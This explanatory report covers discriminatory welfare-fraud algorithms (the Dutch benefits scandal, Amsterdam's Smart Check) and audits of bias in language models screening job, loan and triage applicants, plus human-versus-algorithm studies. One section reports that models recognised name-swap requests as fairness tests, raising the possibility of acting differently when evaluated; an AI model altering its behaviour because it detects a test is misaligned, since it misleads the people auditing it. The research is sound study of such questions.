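In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the office's harsh treatment of 232 families. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not compensate them. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the issue, and it became a public scandal in 2018.

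The regulator reported on the use of nationality in July 2020. In December a parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice*, and in January 2021 the government resigned. According to Deman, at least 35,000 parents were affected, and some lost custody of their children.

The regulator imposed two fines, and taxpayers bore both. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported a fine of €2.75 million for matters that included treating dual nationality as a potential risk, and another of €3.7 million for the blacklist. In explaining the blacklist fine, the regulator blamed the tax office, senior civil servants and the minister for years of negligence and a discriminatory way of working, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen.

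The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts, reviewed the affair at the Dutch parliament's request. In the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), it called the failings "serious and systemic" and said they involved all branches of government, but thought the rule of law had worked in the end. That conclusion seems generous, since many families had spent years in debt by then.

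### Paying the families back

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the office had wrongly accused. By June 2021, about 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Amnesty objected that the flat sum ignored individual circumstances and that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination.

Parents who lost more can claim more, and these claims are now causing the delay. The government's progress letter of September 2026, in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), says that officials had already finished nearly all the individual assessments before this year. What remains is compensation for further harm, such as illness. Parents can list their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, and may get an offer within a month. Or they can tell their story to SGH, a foundation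 started by Princess Laurentien, which works out a sum for them but takes three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation. (After their experience with the tax office, perhaps they don't want to fill in another government form.)

SGH completes about 300 cases a month. It would need to complete at least 675 a month to keep the government's end-of-2027 target within reach, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), member of parliament Moinat put the wait before SGH starts on a claim at 180 days.

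Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that her budget is heading towards €12 billion and that thousands of objections await a decision. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that she expects a year's delay to cost about €200 million more, and that the government will probably miss its target.

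### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. At the time, more than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, and it hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often. The city later gave reporters its code, documents and results for different groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the statistical analysis.

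The city took more precautions than most. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, sex, age and likely proxies such as postcode. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public algorithm register, describes three stages of human review, in which one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, trained staff not to trust the model too much, and consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte.

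The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, but the city continued it. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, labelled with the investigators' conclusions, which the city admitted were partly subjective. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

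The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and compared the results with those of its caseworkers.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
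| Model after correction | Almost no difference | Men, about as before |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted past cases, much as the bank did in the earlier example, so that problems counted less in non-Western applicants' cases and more in Western applicants' cases. This nearly closed the gap but widened another, between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

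The city then ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications during 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners, and women more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases were suspicious. This made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. They find the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it. For example, in a pilot with 800 men and 800 women, a 22% gap could mean that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about one in seven such pilots. The more people the model wrongly flagged, the less plausible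 this explanation becomes. The city couldn't compare the model's bias with that of its caseworkers over the same months, because the model had replaced them.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

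Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had argued all along that no correction could fix the idea. Equalising results for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and the city would struggle to detect it. More fundamentally, he objected to judging people by others' past behaviour. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who hadn't applied.

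Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping Smart Check sent the city back to caseworkers its own tests had found biased. The city promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council has always said so.

### Sweden, France and Britain

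Sweden's social insurance agency pays a benefit to parents who stay at home with a sick child, and it used machine learning to choose which claimants to investigate. In November 2024 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and its partners reported that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners more often than others. The agency said the system complied with Swedish law. It stopped using the model in 2025, while Sweden's data protection authority was examining it.

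France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores claimants partly on income, and a low income raises the score, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. The agency defends the score as a way to find incorrect payments, but it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. Campaigners challenged the model in court in October 2024, arguing that it discriminates against poor and disabled people.

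Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did test its model for detecting fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Its internal assessment, which the *Guardian* published in December 2024, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for race or sex. It said that a member of staff always makes the final decision, and kept the model in use. Human review is not much reassurance on its own, since Dutch civil servants also reviewed every high-scoring application.

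### What agencies decide outside the model

Random checks would show an agency how many errors there are among the people its model doesn't flag. The Swedish agency had done some random checks, which is partly why outsiders could analyse its model. Agencies also have to record the results, including when a claimant did nothing wrong. Rotterdam had never tested its similar model for bias against women, parents or people whose first language wasn't Dutch, and suspended it after reporters found such bias.

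The harm from a wrong fraud flag depends on who bears the burden of proof, so two models with identical error rates could do very different amounts of harm. An innocent claimant may lose an afternoon if the agency has to prove that the claimant made an error and keeps paying benefits in the meantime, but can lose their home if they have to disprove an alleged error without being told what it is.

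Someone also needs the authority to stop the system and a reason to use that authority. Groot Wassink had both, along with test results he would have had to defend in public. The Participation Council could only advise, and Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of the pilot in the month set for its launch. The public register didn't make up for this limited oversight. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff, a claim the pilot did not support.

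People in the Netherlands still disagree about whether any such system is acceptable. Algorithm Audit, which audits government systems, would allow agencies to profile welfare recipients under strict conditions. Researcher Hilde Weerts finds the question difficult, but suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place (quoted in Cursor, *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*). In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination (NL Times, *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*).

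## Do language models discriminate when they screen people?

The Dutch and Amsterdam models learned from an agency's case files, but a language model can screen people without them. Researchers test language models for prejudice by giving them applications and changing who appears to have sent them. In the largest recent tests, the gaps between groups are small and favour Black and female applicants more often than white and male ones. The results are less reassuring when researchers ask the model to suggest a salary instead of answering yes or no, or when they signal identity with something other than a name.

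### How employers do on the same test

A name-based audit submits identical applications that differ only in a name that signals race or sex. British researchers were testing employers with matched applications by about 1970, but the best-known audit is American. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They used birth records to find first names that were much more common in one race than the other, checked in a street survey that people associated each name with the intended race, and then assigned the names to CVs at random. CVs with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black names about one for every 15. The callback rate for Black names was therefore 67% of the rate for white names, well below four-fifths.

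The standard benchmark today is a much larger audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies, with up to four pairs for each job. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The contact rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 points lower than for younger ones.

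Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this audit with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs, from the same kinds of companies, and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a Black name and the other a white name. They showed each model one candidate at a time, with the employer, job title, location and date of the advert. They told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate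 a phone interview.

Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes for only the white candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. The difference is 510 of the 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. This roughly matches the gap among human employers, which is 2.1 points in the main estimate of Kline and colleagues' own paper. Gao and colleagues say the model's gap is larger than the employers', but they put the employers' gap at 1.6 points. The comparison is only approximate in any case, because GPT-3.5 answered yes for 91% of candidates and the employers contacted only 24%.

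None of the other 13 models, all released later, clearly favoured white names or men. The table shows which group each model favoured and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | No clear gap | Women, 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No clear gap | Women, 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
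| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black, 0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |

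Because the test covered so many models, the race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the sex gap for Gemma could easily be due to chance. Most of the other gaps are small in practical terms. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which selected about 22% of men and 28% of women. The men's rate is 79% of the women's, just below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

A small overall gap can hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but the changes almost cancelled out. Some may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. This model's results also call for caution because it answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the prompt was the same, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why.

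### A second audit finds almost nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They were checking a result from Martin Lukk's study of charitable aid, which found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If this held generally, auditors could find bias in either direction by choosing the format.

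Vohra and Ravikiran tested language models on hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care). They wrote each application under 40 different names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four. In each field and format, the researchers planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, making 36 comparisons in total. One or two of these would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard. None of the comparisons met it, and Lukk's reversal did not appear.

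However, in hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants, equivalent to giving one in every 21 Black applicants an extra point. The gap in lending was almost the same. Most gaps in the earlier audit were in the same direction.

How much the null result rules out depends on the format:

- **Yes-or-no decisions.** In hiring, the audit would probably have detected a race gap of half a percentage point, so it would have caught one as large as the human employers'. But this is an average over five models. Qwen3.5, the only model in both audits, favoured Black names by about one point in the first, and an average could hide a gap like that.
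- **Rankings in hiring.** After adding 12,000 more ranked applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. The largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study, for Asian applicants, was 0.067 places.
- **Rankings in lending and triage.** The audit could easily have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's. It could reliably detect only gaps about twice that size in lending and more than three times that size in triage.

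To test their method, the researchers also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The method recovered 96% of the largest gap but could not reliably distinguish the two smallest from zero.

The researchers also nearly reported a false alarm. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall by 0.32 points, but the Black names in that part of the test had ended up on weaker applications. Once both groups had the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

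### Do models know when they are being tested?

The simplest way to compare candidates side by side is to show a model the same CV under four names. Every model in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit gave all four candidates the same rank every time. When the researchers later showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, 89% of the free-text answers described the request as a test of fairness or bias.

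The models also tied every set in which the CVs differed only in a detail such as a hobby, and they called those sets fairness tests just as often, so this behavior isn't enough to conclude that they were hiding a preference. They may simply have given equal CVs equal ranks, as the instructions allowed. Either way, this kind of test can't show how a model would rank candidates who differ more substantially.

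So the researchers relied on disguised sets, which mixed stronger and weaker applications and balanced the names across them. When asked an open question, the models labeled only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. When the question included a list of possible purposes, that rose to 70%. But the models also labeled 74% of the control sets as fairness tests, even though those contained no comparison between groups, so the list seems to have suggested the answer.

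### The order of the candidates

In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised a person's rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest measured effect of race or sex, though the data aren't enough to establish that it was really larger.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found stronger order effects in the opposite direction. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and all four were more likely to choose the better of two CVs when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the better CV less than half the time when it came first.

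An employer therefore can't assume that the first or the last candidate always has an advantage. Order could also produce a gap between ethnic groups without any prejudice about names. If an employer lists candidates alphabetically, groups whose surnames tend to begin with early letters will come first more often. Shuffling the list several times and averaging the results would remove most of this problem.

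### Pay, adverts and context

A model that favours women for interviews may still offer them less money. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found this pattern in models from around 2023. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, but most models recommended lower pay for them.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) studied pay in more detail, mostly with older models. They wrote male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average, whether the prompt described an ordinary recruiter or a senior one with fairness training.

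Those versions differed in more than sex, since a woman might be a "people manager" and a man a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on 300 CVs that changed the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. With the ordinary recruiter prompt, a male name, title and pronouns alone raised the salary in three of four models, by $911 to $1,208. With the senior recruiter prompt, they raised it in only one model. The $1,208 increase came from a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek was also one of the companies whose models most favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit, so testing only interviews or only pay would have given a misleading picture of its models.

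The wording of a job advert can also change the gap. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to score from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's race or sex outright. Some adverts stressed equal opportunity, while others asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate | Equal-opportunity advert | Cultural-fit advert |
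|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |

White candidates had the lowest score for both kinds of advert, so the cultural-fit adverts mostly removed an advantage that the other adverts had given everyone else. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for non-white candidates, because their scores fell furthest. The result for sex is similar. Women scored 0.8 points lower for adverts with forceful language than for adverts with cooperative language, but for the forceful ones they were only 0.13 points behind men. The study does show that an employer can shift the gap between groups by more than a point by changing only the advert.

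Adding realistic context about the employer to the prompt may matter more. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once this context was included. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. That gap is four times the largest race gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, which told the models almost nothing about the employer.

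### Dialect, disability, caste and age

People reveal their background in many ways besides their names. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English without stating anyone's race. Keita and colleagues report that the models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of this dialect, and that instructions to be fair hid the bias without removing it. A model might therefore treat applicants named Lakisha and Emily alike but mark down a covering letter for how it is written. Employers can also defend a preference about writing style more easily than one about names.

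Names don't signal disability either. Kate Glazko and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 ranked a CV lower if it listed disability-related awards, even though an extra award ought to help. A version of GPT-4 customised with principles of inclusion showed less of this bias. Both studies used models that providers have since replaced, so they are better evidence about which signals to test than about how today's models behave.

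The evidence on caste in India is mixed. Roy and colleagues added Indian names to CVs for 14 jobs, half with surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. Some individual gaps were large, such as when GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened CV at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, a surname in the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But they picked out such cases afterwards, and other cases favoured the protected group. Among the earlier studies they cite, one found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, and another found no significant effect of caste in interview transcripts.

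Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues both kept age the same when they compared candidates, so their results don't show whether models discriminate by age. This matters because human employers do, and a review of field experiments cited by Keita and colleagues found that older and disabled applicants faced discrimination at least as severe as ethnic minorities did. These audits also used applications in English, and a model that treats names evenly in English may not do so in other languages.

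Even for race and sex, an average can mislead. In a 2025 audit of about 361,000 CVs, Jiafu An and colleagues found that models scored women higher but Black men lower. Gao and colleagues report the race gap only for both sexes together, so a larger advantage for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men.

### Why might newer models favour Black and female applicants?

Gao and colleagues suspect that the bias changed because of post-training, the further training a model gets once it can predict text. On this theory, early models copied the prejudice in their training text, providers then overcorrected, and the latest models are becoming neutral. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap.

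Other models fit the pattern by release date less well. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The two Llama models came out four months apart in 2024, but the smaller one had a gap of 3.01 points and the larger one had no clear gap. Size may therefore matter as well as date.

Gao and colleagues also point out that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, as one would expect if post-training caused both preferences. But this pattern depends on including GPT-3.5. The correlation between the race and sex gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, and roughly zero without GPT-3.5.

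The evidence about earlier models also comes from GPT-3.5 alone. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models of about the same age favoured women for hiring, and Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2023 audit by Alex Tamkin and colleagues that found favouritism towards women and minorities. Perhaps the direction of the bias has always varied from model to model. A better test of the theory would compare the same model before and after post-training, which Gao and colleagues did not do.

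Another possibility is that models overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias, as Gerszberg and colleagues speculate. This seems unlikely to explain much of the result in Gao and colleagues' audit, where the models saw one candidate at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question about requests about a single candidate, no model called the requests fairness tests.

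The gaps may also arise partly because the models answered without reasoning step by step. Both audits turned this reasoning off where possible. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it back on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This result covers only two models and one task, but the test would be easy to repeat, and employers may well use models with reasoning on.

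### What a clean audit leaves out

A name-based audit can detect only direct discrimination, because the applications it compares are identical except for the name. Suppose a model rejects everyone who has been out of work for two years and approves everyone else. Changing the name never changes the decision, so the audit finds no gap. But if 30% of the women who apply have been out of work that long, and only 5% of the men, the model approves 70% of the women and 95% of the men. The women's selection rate is 74% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule. To find this gap, an auditor needs real applications, or at least realistic ones in which the groups differ as they do in life.

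A model can also pass a bias test because its decisions barely depend on the application. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV. MiniMax-M3's average score for the CV fell from 72 to 60, but when they asked for a yes or no, the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A model that shortlists everyone will treat all names equally. Auditors should therefore check that a system responds to things that should matter, such as qualifications, before they take equal results across names as reassurance.

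An employer buys a product built around a model. The product adds its own instructions, information about the company, and perhaps a cut-off or a ranked list, and recruiters decide how far to follow it. The provider can also change the model without changing the product's name. An audit that found no discrimination in the model therefore wouldn't settle a claim against the product, such as the one in *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending American lawsuit over hiring software. An audit of the product could also miss discrimination if it reported only an average over all employers, just as the average for human employers hid the fact that some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

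## Do automated decisions discriminate less than human ones?

Automated decisions sometimes discriminate less than human ones, but more often in simulations than in use. Researchers who simulate replacing human decision-makers with an algorithm tend to find large gains. In practice, most organisations give the algorithm's score to a judge, recruiter or caseworker, who may ignore it or follow it too readily. In the courts where researchers have checked the results, most of the predicted gains did not appear.

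### The case from bail hearings

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released, so it is a natural task for an algorithm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the New York study behind the 42% cut in jailing mentioned earlier. It also estimates that choosing whom to jail by predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. "Crime" in these figures means failing to return to court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, but the simulated rates of violent and other crime fell too.

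The results on race depend on how the court uses the ranking. If it jails as many people as before and goes by risk alone, Black defendants make up a slightly larger share of those in jail than they did under the judges. When the researchers required equal release rates for every race, the cut in crime was still about 23%. So a court could have reduced the racial gap at little cost, but only by choosing to, and by using different cut-offs for different races. (American employers may not do that with test scores.)

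### Nobody knows what the rejected would have done

Outcomes are known only for the people whom an earlier decision-maker accepted, such as the defendants a judge released or the applicants an employer hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, court records don't show which jailed defendants would have turned up for their court dates if a judge had released them.

The uncertainty can be large. Suppose a bank accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those 600 fall behind on their loans. An auditor who looks only at the loans will conclude that the bank was right 90% of the time. But if all 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the bank's decisions were correct for only 540 of the 1,000 applicants, and if none would have, they were correct for 940. Its true accuracy is somewhere between 54% and 94%.

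The lack of outcomes for rejected applicants weakens the argument that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect. Rerunning a formula with the applicant's sex changed won't show whether the people it rejects deserved rejection. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that the missing outcomes may cause accuracy checks and searches for a less discriminatory alternative to reach the wrong answer. For some systems, though, their method finds an alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

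Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the problem partly by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose each of two judges has 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 100 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 85 miss court. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 900 behaved, so they can start with that group and hypothetically jail the 100 people the algorithm rates as highest risk. If 40 of those 100 missed court, 60 absences remain among the other 800. The algorithm has then released as many people as the strict judge with 25 fewer absences, and the comparison uses only recorded outcomes.

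This technique can test only decisions to jail more people than a lenient judge would. Both headline figures also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed. To estimate how those people would have behaved, the researchers had to assume they were much like released defendants with similar records. That assumption could be wrong if the judge noticed something in court that isn't in the records.

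Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have misjudged the risk, or may think jail is wrong for teenagers.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a less favourable result. A judge saw a risk score in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that the score didn't make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made them less accurate. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Dane County score was a simple points system, like most scores courts use, and much cruder than the New York algorithm.

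### Better prediction can widen a gap

Many studies of lending compare an old formula with a new one. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used American mortgage records to compare default predictions from a traditional statistical model and a machine learning model. The machine learning model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it.

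This can happen even if the new model estimates everyone's risk correctly and can't identify who is Black. Suppose the old formula gives everyone in an income band a 10% risk of default, and the band contains equal numbers of Black and white borrowers. The new model uses more detail and splits the band into two equal halves, with risks of 6% and 14%. If 60% of the white borrowers and 40% of the Black borrowers belong in the safer half, the average risk is 9.2% for white borrowers and 10.8% for Black ones. A lender that charges for risk will start charging Black borrowers higher rates on average.

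Another possible explanation is that the new model inferred borrowers' race from other inputs. Fuster and colleagues tested for this and attributed most of the change to the model's greater flexibility. In their simulation of a whole credit market, machine learning slightly narrowed the racial gap in who could get a loan but widened the gap in what borrowers paid. Which effect matters more to a family depends on how close it is to being refused a loan.

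In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Robert Bartlett and colleagues compared people and machines more directly. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Taking the loan officer out of the process narrowed this gap in only part of the market. Lenders that took applications entirely online had gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

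### Hiring in the field

In name-based audits, most recent language models show smaller race gaps than the 2.1 points found among large American employers. Field studies of real applicants are rarer. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers and were about half as likely to report that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their sex. The drop in reports is encouraging, but it reflects only discrimination that applicants noticed, and fairer interviews may not lead to fairer hiring decisions.

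*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023), by Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci, reports two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Evaluators rated women lower than men without AI scores, but the gap closed when they could see the scores. More women also completed their applications when they knew that AI would assess them, apparently because they expected less bias.

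A hiring algorithm can find better candidates while reducing diversity. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman compared two algorithms for screening CVs at a large American company. The standard one chose applicants who resembled past successes. Its picks were more likely to get a job offer than the recruiters' picks, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The other algorithm gave extra credit to applicants about whom the company knew little, so that it could learn from interviewing them. This algorithm also improved on the recruiters' choices, and it selected a more diverse group. The standard algorithm was affected by selective labels, since its data included few past successes from groups that the company had rarely interviewed.

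### What judges did with risk scores

Many rules, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems, rely on a human reviewer to catch an algorithm's mistakes. American courts provide some of the longest records of how reviewers behave.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, so it recommended a lighter alternative for those who scored below a cut-off. Judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

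The score influenced judges but didn't achieve much. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one. Sentences became shorter for low scorers and longer for high scorers, so the overall rate of imprisonment didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the score changed the treatment of defendants under 23 compared with older ones, and how much their treatment would have changed if judges had always followed the score.

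| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | As judges used the score | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | Up 4 points | Up 15 points |
| Sentence length | Up 12% | Up 53% |

By departing from the formula, the judges therefore protected a group that it would have treated much more harshly. Their departures also suggest that simulations like the one in New York may overstate how often judges err, because those simulations count deliberate leniency as a bad prediction. But in the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the score strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall.

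The evidence on race is mixed. The 2019 version found no sign that the score had changed racial gaps statewide, although it couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, but judges were also more likely to overlook a high score if the defendant was white.

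### Recommendations and blame

Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommendation can matter more than the prediction behind it. From March 2011, the state gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24 based on twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and lacking a settled local address added 2 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Judges learned only whether the total was low (up to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. About 90% of cases were low or moderate, but judges released the defendant without requiring money in only 32% of those cases.

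In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate risk score. The scoring stayed the same, so better prediction could not explain any change in judges' behaviour. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high, before and after the law. The recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common for defendants near the line. That estimate accounts for the roughly one in five cases in which judges had previously not looked at the risk level.

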